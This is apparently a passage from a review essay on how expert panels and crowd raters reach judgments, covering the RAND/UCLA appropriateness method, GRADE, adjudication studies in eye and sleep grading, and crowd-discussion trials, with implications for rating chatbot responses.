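Fitch and colleagues report very few discrepancies between the classic rule and IPRAS across more than 16,400 scenarios, and say that researchers who examined the discrepancies generally found the IPRAS result more logical. When only the classic rule shows disagreement, most of the ratings tend to lie at one end of the scale, as they do here. Still, a third of this panel thinks the procedure does more harm than good, so the classic rule is the better choice if wrongly classifying the procedure as "appropriate" could kill someone.

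Both rules test for opposing camps and do not require broad support. Ratings of 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7 result in "appropriate" under either rule, although only five of the nine members favour the procedure. The first panel had six members in favour but received a weaker verdict under the classic rule because more of its members were opposed.

### The use of a third verdict

If the nine ratings were settled by majority vote, doctors would get the same instruction from a split panel as from a unanimous one. The label "uncertain" lets doctors see that the experts have not settled the question, and lets researchers see where a new trial would be most useful. It also takes some pressure off panel members, who don't have to pretend to agree when they can't.

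However, nine ratings of 5 and a panel split between 2s and 8s both produce the verdict "uncertain". In the first case, the members may agree that benefits and harms are balanced, or they may all be unsure. In the second, most members are confident, and some must be wrong unless they value the outcomes differently. A developer who used this verdict for response pairs would also need to keep the ratings, because a pair that everyone considers a tie needs different treatment from a pair that divides people.

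The third verdict can also be common. *Determining the Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization for Chronic Neck Pain* (Coulter, Whitley and colleagues, 2018) reports that a panel rated between 8.6% and 20.4% of scenarios appropriate, depending on the group of scenarios. The average median rating was between 3.9 and 4.7. Discussion increased agreement, but the ratings would often not have given a doctor clear instructions.

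### Separating evidence from values

A RAND/UCLA rating combines a prediction with a value judgment. If a member gives an operation a 3, the rating doesn't show whether they doubt that it works or believe that it works but think the pain relief isn't worth the risk of a stroke. *Appropriateness of Care* (McClellan and Brook, 1992) examined one way to separate the prediction from the value judgment. For 45 scenarios about surgery on the main artery in the neck, it compared a panel's overall ratings with ratings calculated from the same experts' estimates of how likely specific outcomes were.

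Many guideline organisations now make a similar separation with GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. For each important outcome, such as death or pain, reviewers first grade the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies are biased, contradict one another, give imprecise estimates, or concern patients or treatments that differ from those the guideline covers, or if unpublished results appear to be missing. They can raise the grade for observational studies for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

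The panel then decides separately whether to recommend the treatment and how strongly. A strong recommendation means that almost all informed people would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that most would but many would not. The decision depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, how much people value each outcome, and practical matters such as cost.

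The strength of a recommendation can therefore differ from the certainty of the evidence. Suppose large trials show precisely how many strokes a drug prevents and how many serious bleeds it causes. The certainty is high, but the recommendation should be conditional if some people fear a stroke more and others fear a bleed more. A panel may also strongly recommend a cheap, harmless precaution against a deadly risk even when the evidence is weak.

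GRADE panels can record these decisions on a form called an evidence-to-decision framework. One of its questions is whether people differ, or may differ, in how much they value the main outcomes. The panel writes down its answer and the research or experience behind it, so a reader who rejects the recommendation can find the step where they disagree with the panel. For the necklace question, a panel could report high certainty that 60% of people prefer the short answer and still make only a conditional recommendation to give it.

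Panellists may not act on information about patients' values. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes two RAND panels, one on treatments for back pain and one on treatments for neck pain, that heard presentations about what patients wanted. Members of the back-pain panel changed 8 of their 8,100 ratings because of patients' preferences, and the neck-pain panel changed 162 of 8,184. Panellists may already have taken those preferences into account, or they may have thought them irrelevant to whether a treatment was appropriate.

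The evidence also leaves room for interpretation. Wong, Brierley and Brouwers (2012), in *What is the Best Way to Produce Consensus and Buy in*, describe a study of radiotherapy before rectal cancer surgery, which suggested no difference between a short course and a long one combined with chemotherapy. European and North American doctors each took the result as support for the course they already used, which was the short one in Europe and the long one in North America.

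### Consensus conferences

Some panels have to agree on a text, as in the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health first held in 1977. Logullo and colleagues describe a format in which experts present the evidence to a neutral panel drawn from professional and community life, and the panel then writes recommendations. The panel has no standard way to reach a decision. According to Fitch and colleagues, these conferences often last two days or more and don't end until the participants have agreed on a written statement.

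A conference can quickly produce clear and influential advice. Wong and colleagues credit a National Institutes of Health statement with making five weeks of radiotherapy after rectal cancer surgery the North American standard in the 1990s. But an agreed text leaves out more than a table of ratings does. Wong and colleagues describe an Ontario guideline panel whose members accepted that the harms of radiotherapy before surgery might outweigh the benefits for some patients. The panel recommended it for those patients anyway, partly because hospitals did not yet report scans and tissue samples uniformly enough to identify them. That may have been a sensible compromise, but someone who read only the recommendation would not learn of the panel's concern about those patients.

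### Whether another panel would say the same

If a panel's verdicts reflect the evidence, a second panel of similar experts should reach mostly the same verdicts. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues tested this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (1998) with three panels on hysterectomy and three on procedures that restore blood flow to the heart. The researchers drew each panel's nine members at random from experts nominated by medical societies, while keeping the mix of specialties. The three panels on each topic rated the same scenarios without contact with one another.

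| Question about each scenario | Agreement between two panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Fitch and colleagues conjecture that panels are more reliable when they have stronger evidence, as the heart panels did. Raw agreement fits this explanation, but kappa for whether a scenario is "inappropriate" is almost identical for the two procedures. The prevalence problem probably lowers the heart panels' kappa, since the figures imply that they called roughly 5% of their scenarios inappropriate, compared with more than a third for the hysterectomy panels. Gwet's AC1 would be about 0.94 for the heart panels and 0.58 for the hysterectomy panels. The support for the explanation therefore depends on which coefficient is used, and a comparison of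 only two procedures couldn't establish it anyway.

When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's judgments to real patients, the share of operations classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, so one panel's standards would classify about twice as many operations that way as another's. The share classified as necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers concluded that the method could help compare groups of patients but should not be the sole basis for an individual's care. Developers should probably be equally cautious and trust a panel's average over many response pairs more than its judgment on one.

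These kappas also don't distinguish "uncertain" from "appropriate", because the researchers counted both as "not inappropriate". Two panels could agree perfectly by this measure even if one called a scenario "appropriate" and the other called it "uncertain".

A panel's ratings can be reproducible and still be wrong, so researchers have also compared them with patient outcomes. Fitch and colleagues describe a 1984 panel on surgery to clear the main artery in the neck, which had only one randomised trial to consult. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, covering about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and contradicted none. In another study, heart patients who received a procedure that a panel had called necessary were less likely to die than similar patients who did not. This second result is weaker evidence, because doctors may have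 avoided operating on patients who were sicker in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

In *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research on the method and judged it good enough for measuring the overuse and underuse of surgery, which is a narrower use than deciding what to do for one patient.

### Who sits on the panel

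Shekelle and colleagues kept the mix of specialties constant. Changing the mix shifts the ratings in a predictable direction, because people who perform a procedure tend to rate it more highly than people who don't.

In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) re-examined the ratings of a nine-member RAND panel on surgery for a swollen main artery in the abdomen. The panel's three vascular surgeons, who perform this operation, gave the 782 scenarios an average appropriateness rating of 5.1, while the other six doctors gave 4.5. On necessity, which the panel rated for 221 scenarios, the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the others 5.8. This difference was not visible in the panel's combined ratings, and it explained why the panel's conclusions differed so much from the recommendations of the surgeons' own societies.

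The same thing happens outside surgery. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two panels' ratings of spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel was all chiropractors, and the other was a mix of chiropractors and medical doctors. Both rated more scenarios inappropriate than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely to call a scenario appropriate.

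When a verdict depends on a few ratings, changing one can change the verdict. In the nine-rating example, suppose a specialist who rates the scenario 4 replaces the member who rated it 3. Only two low ratings remain, so the panel no longer counts as disagreeing under the classic rule, and the verdict changes from "uncertain" to "appropriate".

None of these comparisons shows that money is the reason. Surgeons earn their living from operations, but they also see the results firsthand, and people who believe in surgery are more likely to become surgeons. The comparisons also can't show which group is right. Excluding the specialists would remove a possible bias, but it would also remove the members who know most about the procedure.

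### Safeguards and the role of the chair

The usual remedy is a mixed panel. Fitch and colleagues recommend asking medical societies and universities for several nominations, checking each candidate's record, and choosing people without conflicts of interest. Many guideline organisations also require members to declare their financial interests, and do not let members with a direct stake vote on the relevant recommendations.

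A panel that mixes specialties can still be unbalanced. An American panel on heart procedures had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who performed angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon), one cardiologist who did not, and two general physicians. Six of the nine members performed one of the two procedures the panel was rating.

The chair, whom the manual calls the moderator, also has a lot of influence. Fitch and colleagues advise choosing a doctor who knows the research but doesn't specialise in the procedure. Before the meeting, the chair studies the first ratings to find the scenarios the panel disagreed on. During the meeting, the chair draws out quiet members and brings the discussion back to the evidence. If one member's ratings are far from the others', the chair asks for that member's views on that kind of patient, without revealing that they are the outlier.

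Fitch and colleagues argue that good chairing can largely control the social pressure that Delphi's inventors wanted to avoid by keeping people apart. They have run many such panels, but they also have a stake in the method. They advise organisers to avoid domineering people and those with rigid views on the subject, but an organiser could easily mistake a well-founded minority opinion for rigidity.

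In *A demonstration of using formal consensus methods within guideline development*, Carter, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) describe other safeguards used by a committee of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The committee was writing advice on feeding newborn babies through a vein, and for several topics it did not expect to find usable trials. Without usable trials, such committees usually talk until they agree, which favours confident speakers, but this one rated 28 statements anonymously. Its members included two mothers whose babies had needed the treatment, and the chair didn't rate the statements because he had helped to prepare them.

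Members could also say that they didn't know enough to judge a statement, and the organisers left those answers out of the percentages. A statement passed if at least 80% of the remaining members rated it 7 or higher. The organisers rewrote statements with 60–80% support and normally dropped those with less, though they kept three whose problems were easy to fix. Ten statements passed at first, and seven more passed after rewriting. Under this rule, the nine ratings in the earlier example would have led to a rewrite, since 67% of the members were in favour. Rewriting is useful when a disagreement comes from bad wording, but it can also produce a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept. One statement about filters passed easily but did not address the question the committee cared about.

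### What could carry over to chatbot responses

RAND/UCLA panels rate types of patient, not individual patients, and other people match real cases to those types. A panel on chatbots could likewise rate types of request, described in enough detail that members picture the same user. "Is coffee good for you?" would become several scenarios, one of them about a person with high blood pressure. The 1-to-9 scale could run from "response A is much better for this user" to "response B is much better", and the rule for disagreement would separate contested pairs of responses from clear ones.

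The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method has already been used to judge written material as well as surgery. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes 14 people, including patients, ethicists, researchers and drug company staff, who rated advice on explaining clinical studies to potential participants. After the first round, 34 recommendations were classed as appropriate, 19 as uncertain and none as inappropriate. In *Utility of RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in validating multiple-choice questions on ECG*, nine panellists, who met online, used the method to check exam questions about heart recordings. Neither panel had to choose between two answers to the same person.

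GRADE's separation of facts from values would also be useful. If a chatbot recommends two medicines that are dangerous together, a panel can cite research on the combination and firmly reject the response. When judging the warm reply to the user who believed in a flat Earth, panel members would have to say whether they were predicting its effect on the user or objecting to the chatbot's failure to correct a falsehood. Raters who give only a safety label don't have to specify which they mean.

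A panel on chatbots would lack a body of evidence about outcomes. Heart specialists can read trials that followed patients for years. A panel judging a chatbot's medical advice can read the same trials, but those trials don't show what people do after a chatbot answers them. A long list of warnings might prevent mistakes, or it might make people stop reading before the warning that matters. Without studies of users, panellists would have to guess, and nobody could later check their ratings as researchers checked the 1984 ratings of neck artery surgery.

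The newborn-feeding committee shows that a panel can work without trials, but it had established physiology and ten good-quality guidelines from other organisations to draw on. Carter and colleagues warn that those guidelines may have rested on informal agreement. A panel on chatbots with nothing to review would mainly record what its members already believed.

Developers could produce some of the missing evidence by randomly giving users one of two responses and checking what they understood or did afterwards. This would help with medical advice and perhaps with the flat Earth. For the necklace, the most important outcome is whether the user was happy with the answer, and an expert panel can judge that no better than ordinary raters.

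## Trials that compare discussion with voting

The most direct way to compare discussion with voting is to collect both from the same people on the same items. Researchers have done this with eye photographs, sleep recordings and short texts. Raters usually label everything alone, then review the items they labeled differently and try to agree, a procedure that medical researchers call adjudication. Researchers can count the labels from before the discussion to find what a vote would have produced.

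### Eye specialists before and after discussion

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-step scale. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade 1,813 usable photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed. Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors with less specialised training in the retina, also graded the photographs but did not discuss them.

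| Grader | Moderate or worse cases found | Weighted kappa with the agreed grade |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74.4–82.1% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 0.91 |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9–76.4% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 0.87 |

Voting found many of the cases that a single specialist missed. Discussion then changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs (6%), raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. Of the 210 photographs with an agreed grade of moderate or worse, the vote had missed 25 (11.9%) by giving them a milder grade.

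### The yardstick problem

These figures can't show that discussion is more accurate than voting, because the grade agreed in discussion is also the standard for scoring both methods, so discussion is always counted as correct. Suppose two specialists call a photograph healthy and the third sees a small bleed. If the third persuades the others, the agreed grade becomes "moderate" and the vote counts as a miss, even if the bleed was really a speck of dust on the lens and the vote was right.

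Using the agreed grade as the standard can also make the vote look more accurate than it was, because the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had differed. If all three missed the same bleed, the vote and the agreed grade were both wrong, but the vote counts as correct.

One of the three specialists' grades from before any discussion had a kappa of 0.91 with the grades the group later agreed on, as high as the majority's. That specialist may have been the best grader or the most persuasive one, and the study's data can't show which.

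The ophthalmologists' vote is a somewhat fairer test, because they had no part in setting the agreed grades. A retina specialist examined the 193 photographs on which their majority differed from the agreed grade. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed or wrongly reported microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 39, the disagreement depended on whether a mark was real or came from the camera. A colleague can point to such details, so discussion probably did correct many real mistakes.

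However, the ophthalmologists also lacked the definitions that the specialists had worked out during discussion. Krause and colleagues report that the standard definitions were unclear on some points, such as whether numerous bleeds made a case moderate or severe, and that the three specialists settled on more precise ones. For a related condition, swelling near the centre of the retina, some specialists had counted fatty deposits within two optic-disc widths of the centre, while others had counted only those within one. A vote under the old definitions would differ from the agreed grade even if everyone saw the same things in the photograph. Much of the benefit might therefore come from the sharper definitions, which a developer could give to independent raters, but the study did not test this.

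A panel's decisions can be partly checked by having a second panel grade the same cases. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four used an online tool in which members took turns reviewing the disputed photographs until they agreed. Two of the online panels discussed only the overall grade and had kappas of 0.943 and 0.948 with the in-person panel. The other two used a rubric based on individual features of the disease, had kappas of 0.921 and 0.963, and needed fewer rounds to agree.

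One panel's grades are therefore unlikely to reflect only the views of a persuasive member. But all five panels could share a mistaken convention, and the comparison did not include votes. The panels' votes might have agreed almost as well, since most photographs in this field are easy to grade. In Krause and colleagues' study, discussion left 94% of the majority grades unchanged.

In a small study, majority voting was at least as reproducible as two other grading methods. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, had experienced readers grade photographs of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale. They compared a single reader, a majority of three or more readers, and a pair of readers with a senior colleague to settle disagreements. They repeated each method to test its reproducibility. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three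 methods and highest for the majority. However, the majority method classed 11% of the images as ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two, so the researchers recommended the method with a senior colleague. If the ungradable images were the difficult ones, the majority's higher kappa may partly reflect an easier set. The senior colleague settled disagreements alone, so the study provides little evidence about discussion.

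Krause and colleagues note that diagnosing retinal swelling properly requires stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina. Researchers could check both the vote and the agreed grade against such scans, so neither would have to serve as the standard for the other. AI feedback data seldom has an equivalent test.

### What the agreed grades did for the AI model

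Krause and colleagues also trained an AI model to grade photographs and concluded that a small set of adjudicated grades had substantially improved it. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random photograph with moderate or worse disease above a random one without it. That chance rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one, judged against the grades the specialists agreed on.

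But the researchers also changed several things besides the grading method. They trained on more photographs, raised the resolution from 299 to 779 pixels on each side, adopted a newer network design and combined ten models. Higher resolution alone raised the earlier model's score from 0.942 to 0.960. The researchers used the adjudicated set, which contained only 3,737 photographs, to choose settings such as the resolution. The model learned directly from 1,665,151 other photographs. The researchers did not build a second model with settings chosen using voted grades, so adjudication's share of the improvement is unknown. They left the effect of adjudicated labels in the training data to future work.

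The study gives better evidence that agreed grades help developers notice progress. When the researchers scored the model's detection of mild or worse disease against the specialists' majority vote, higher resolution seemed to improve it by less than one percentage point. When they used the agreed grades instead, the score rose from 0.952 to 0.984. By majority vote, the specialists had graded 58 of the 125 mild cases in the test photographs as healthy, so a model that correctly detected disease in those cases would have scored lower. The agreed grades also gave more precise estimates of performance, which made it easier to tell a real improvement from chance.

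### Questions with answers from outside the group

Three studies of online workers avoid the yardstick problem by using an outside rulebook. Workers in each study judged whether a sentence shows that a particular person lived in a particular place. The official rules are not always obvious. For example, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but a city official does not count as having lived in the city.

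Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, used these sentences, some similar ones about where people had died, and product reviews that might be sarcastic. All the workers first labelled the texts alone. What happened next depended on their condition:

- 24 workers looked at the texts again and could change their answers.
- 26 workers also saw how others in their group had answered.
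- 316 workers discussed disputed texts in a group chat, in groups of two or three, and then answered again privately.

Accuracy on the sentences rose significantly above that of the workers' first answers only in the discussion condition. The comparison separates the effect of exchanging reasons from the effects of reconsidering an answer and knowing the vote. In Delphi experiments, some of the gain may have come from answering twice.

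The result is limited because only 25 sentences had known answers and the two comparison groups were small. Workers could also change an answer to "irresolvable", and the researchers left those answers out of the accuracy score, so some of the measured gain could have come from dropping wrong answers rather than correcting them. For example, if a worker gets six of ten sentences right and then marks three of the four wrong ones irresolvable, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 86% (six of seven).

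In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested a simpler exchange that doesn't require people to be online together. A worker answers and writes a reason, and a later worker who disagrees reads that reason and can change their own answer. Accuracy was 59% for workers who only answered and 71% for those who also wrote and read reasons. But the second group was already right 66% of the time before reading anyone else's reason, so more than half of the gain may have come from having to justify an answer. Some careless workers may also have avoided the longer task, though drop-out rates were similar.

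Arguments can also mislead people. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one. Drapeau and colleagues also wrote some arguments themselves. Apparently because these were better written, they changed workers' answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be towards the right answer.

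*Cicero* (2018) describes a trial in which pairs of workers who disagreed about a sentence debated it in a text chat, where they could respond to each other's arguments. Their accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for workers who read a single opposing reason. The chats took about 225 seconds each, compared with 14 seconds for reading a reason and reconsidering. Both groups were small, with 38 workers in the chats and 12 in the comparison.

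The researchers prepared the workers by condensing the official rules into five with short names, so that workers could cite them in the chat. Workers also practised recognising good arguments and had to pass a quiz. When workers changed their answers, 79% of the changes came from a partner's argument and 18% from a better understanding of the task. Untrained raters given vague instructions may not achieve the same gains from discussion.

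*Cicero* also describes a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. Workers had to find the word related to one set of clues but not to another. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, the largest gain in any of these trials. But only 12 people took part, and no comparison group looked at the puzzles a second time without discussing them. The researchers had also written each puzzle to have one best answer and checked this with expert testers, so a worker who found the answer could prove it to the others.

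Discussion did not clearly make workers better at later items. On new sentences that they judged alone, workers who had discussed earlier ones were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for workers who had neither discussed nor read reasons. The trial had so few workers that this difference could be due to chance.

The three studies are less independent than they seem. *Cicero*'s 23 sentences came mostly from the 20 that Drapeau and colleagues had used, and Schaekermann and colleagues took their sentences from the same collection. The finding that discussion improves these labels therefore depends heavily on a few dozen sentences.

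### Argument and a latent-label model on equal budgets

Instead of paying for discussion, a developer could pay more independent raters and combine their answers with a latent-label model. Drapeau and colleagues compared these two options. They collected answers from 68 workers who judged the sentences alone and 37 who could also exchange reasons. They then simulated what each method would achieve with the same budget per sentence, up to $1.20, at five cents a task.

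| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent answers, majority vote | 58% |
| Independent answers, latent-label model | 64% |
| Exchange of reasons, then latent-label model | 84% |

Extra independent answers stopped helping after three or four workers, because most people misread the harder sentences in the same way. The latent-label model couldn't correct a mistake that most workers shared. A worker who explained the relevant rule gave the others information that was missing from their votes.

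Argument had some advantages in this comparison. Drapeau and colleagues chose 20 of the sentences that earlier workers found hardest, where a majority is most likely to be wrong. On ordinary items, a vote would do better and discussion would have less to correct. The right answer was also "yes" for all 20 sentences, so someone who always answered yes would have scored 100%. The trial therefore can't show whether argument makes people more discerning or just more willing to say yes.

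The 84% also depends on a filter that kept only workers whose written reasons during training were relatively complex, as measured by a readability formula. The researchers did not apply this filter to the workers who answered alone. The filtered workers' first answers were hardly better than other people's, so the filter doesn't explain the gain by itself, but it seems to have selected people who could tell a good argument from a bad one. The simulated budget covered the tasks on each sentence, but not the cost of training workers or of recruiting those whom the filter rejected.

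This is the only trial here that compares a latent-label model with an exchange of reasons on equal budgets. The workers exchanged single written arguments, so it doesn't test live discussion. *Cicero* reports that its conversations were more accurate than MicroTalk with a latent-label model, but cost more.

### Disagreements that remain after discussion

A vote nearly always produces a label, but discussion can end without one, and those failures may be informative. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied this with 36 experts who classify stages of sleep. Such experts divide a night's recording into 30-second windows and assign each to one of five stages, from awake to deep sleep.

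The researchers formed 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's recording. The recordings contained 10,349 windows. Working alone, the members disagreed on 4,543 of them, or 44%. The members then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. They saw the others' labels and reasons, but not their names, and had to cite at least one rule from the official scoring manual for each decision. After three rounds, 1,667 of the disputed windows, or 37%, remained unresolved. The share of all windows on which all three members agreed had risen from 56% to 84%.

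Schaekermann and colleagues used a regression to find out which disagreements stayed unresolved. The table converts some of their results into odds ratios. A value of 2 means that the odds of a disagreement staying unresolved doubled when the factor was present, and a value below 1 means that the odds fell.

| Factor | Effect on the odds of staying unresolved |
|---|---|
| Only some members cited slow brain waves | × 167 |
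| Only some members cited a brief arousal from sleep | × 6.6 |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease | × 2.5 |
| Members filtered the signal differently on screen | × 2.3 |
| Members differed in years of experience | × 1.8 |
| The signal was more complex overall | × 0.57 |
| Members differed in professional credentials | × 0.39 |
| Only some members cited a major body movement | × 0.06 |

The largest effects came from disagreements about which features were present. This result is less informative than it looks, because the manual uses slow waves to identify deep sleep. An expert who chooses deep sleep will normally cite slow waves and one who chooses another stage will not, so a panel that disagrees about the stage will almost inevitably disagree about the feature too. Such a record still shows which of the manual's rules need attention.

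The effects of experience, credentials and disease are also uncertain because the regression covers thousands of windows but only 12 panels, and only three patients had Parkinson's. One stubborn panel could therefore account for much of an apparent effect.

The most practical finding may be that experts sometimes disagreed because their screens displayed the same data differently. In early face-to-face sessions, they sometimes agreed as soon as they adjusted how the screen displayed the signal, without further argument. Similarly, two raters may disagree about a chatbot's reply because one saw a formatted table and the other saw the raw text.

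The study can't show that the resolved labels were more accurate, because it had no independent measure of accuracy, no comparison with a vote, and no group that saw the other members' labels without their reasons. The screen showed how many members had chosen each stage, so some experts may have given in to a majority. The experts trusted the final labels more than their own first ones, but people who have just reached an agreement would probably say so. Discussion did change measurements that doctors use. The share of the night classed as rapid-eye-movement sleep fell on average, with changes ranging from −7.5% to +1.4%.

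In the 2018 crowd study, workers discussed their disagreement and then chose reasons for it from a list. When everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of agreeing were about a ninth of what they were when nobody did. The odds were about a quarter as high when everyone blamed a vague definition as when nobody did, and similarly low when everyone blamed contradictory evidence. Workers chose these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

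The result for vague definitions conflicts with the eye study, where discussion cleared up the grey areas. This may be because the three retina specialists were setting the standard and could decide what "moderate" meant, while the online workers had no authority to settle what counted as sarcasm. If so, discussion among hired raters will not fix an unclear instruction unless they can send the question to someone who can rewrite the instruction.

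Agreement was also a poor sign that a task had a right answer. After the regression controlled for the other factors, groups resolved disputes about sarcasm at least as readily as disputes about the sentences. On sentences with known answers, groups that said the case needed more expertise were more likely to agree on the wrong label. Similarly, in Delphi experiments, people who knew little about a question converged without becoming more accurate.

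Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, describes a way to choose which items to discuss. Raters mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. If individual raters give wide ranges, the item is ambiguous, and the organisers add context. If the ranges differ between raters, the organisers send the item to discussion. Chen's experiments measured how far ambiguity and disagreement fell, but not whether the final ratings were more accurate. The approach would still avoid discussion of questions like "Is coffee good for you?", where raters mainly need to know who is asking.

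### Whether groups simply followed the majority

Schaekermann and colleagues concluded that their crowd discussions discouraged groupthink, which they describe as blindly following the majority. Among 136 discussions that began with two workers against one, they found no significant difference between the number that ended in agreement on the majority's answer and the number that ended any other way (p = 0.44).

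The non-significant result does not support their conclusion, because it does not prove that the two numbers are equal. Even equal numbers would prove little here, because the "other" outcomes included both groups that the minority had won over and groups that had not agreed. For example, if the majority won 68 discussions, the minority won 8, and 60 ended without agreement, the test would compare 68 with 68 and show no difference, although the majority had won about nine in ten of the discussions that reached agreement.

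The pay also encouraged agreement. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents for each case in which every member of the group gave the correct expert answer, so one dissenter could cost the others their bonus. Few cases had an expert answer, and the researchers eventually paid every group that had agreed on one of the two labels. Workers had some protection against pressure because they gave their final answers privately and could choose "irresolvable".

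To test whether discussion works through reasons, a trial could use questions with known answers and compare how often a lone dissenter prevails when right and when wrong. If reasons persuade people, dissenters should prevail far more often when they are right. This would be a better test than counting majority wins, because a majority can win by being right.

Drapeau and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence that discussion can overturn a wrong majority. The majority of independent workers was wrong on about 42% of the sentences, however many people answered. Accuracy reached 84% when workers exchanged reasons, which could hardly have happened unless the exchange overturned some of those majorities. In the experiments on the crowd classification problem, by contrast, people saw only how others had voted, and wrong majorities grew.

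In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) propose that a rater discuss an item with a language model acting as a Socratic questioner, instead of with other raters. They designed the method for datasets that preserve raters' different perspectives. The rater doesn't have to wait for a partner or face two colleagues who disagree with them. But because one model questions every rater, a slant in its questions could lead hundreds of them to the same error.

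### Which tasks showed gains

The trials differ in what they compared discussion with and in how they checked the result.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | Eye photographs | Majority vote | The panel's own agreed grade |
| Ali and colleagues | Eye photographs | Other panels' discussions | The in-person panel's agreed grade |
| Schaekermann and colleagues (2019) | Sleep stages | Labels before discussion | None |
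| Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) | Sentences and sarcasm | A second look, with or without the votes | Official rules for sentences, none for sarcasm |
| Drapeau and colleagues | Sentences | Majority vote and latent-label model | Official rules |
| *Cicero* | Sentences and word puzzles | One written argument, for sentences only | Official rules, or the researchers' answers |

Accuracy clearly rose only on the sentences and the word puzzles, where one person could show another why an answer was wrong by pointing to a rule or a clue. Eye photographs probably belong in the same group, because many disputes were about small details that somebody had missed. For sleep stages and sarcasm, the trials show only that people agreed more often.

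Some feedback tasks resemble those that gained from discussion, because one rater can point out to the others a dangerous pair of medicines, a mistake in a calculation, or a breach of a clearly written safety rule. Even there, discussion may not be worthwhile for every item. *Cicero* suggests that developers who need training data may do better to collect more labels and accept some noise, reserving argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

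None of these trials asked people to choose between two chatbot responses. Researchers could test whether discussion improves such choices by giving two groups the same response pairs and the same budget. One group would discuss its disagreements. The other would have more raters, all working alone, and a latent-label model would combine their answers. The researchers would then check both sets of labels against evidence that neither group had produced, such as whether users of a medical chatbot understood the advice.

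## What happens when experts judge AI responses

When ordinary raters disagree about medical or psychological advice, a developer can hire experts. But experts also disagree about chatbot replies, and they rarely have a rulebook or a scan that could show who is right. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how much psychiatrists agreed when judging replies about mental health, and concluded that neither more training nor adjudication would resolve their differences. If this conclusion is right, an expert panel has little to offer where developers badly need expert advice.

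### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and drug use. They varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four chatbots (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages, which produced 360 replies.

Three psychiatrists began with a 90-minute calibration session, in which they went through the scales, scored practice replies and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies alone on eight factors, without knowing which chatbot had written them. Each factor had a written description for every score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

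| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
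| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Each single-rater ICC (the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies) was below 0.40, which is "poor" on the scale the researchers chose. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56.

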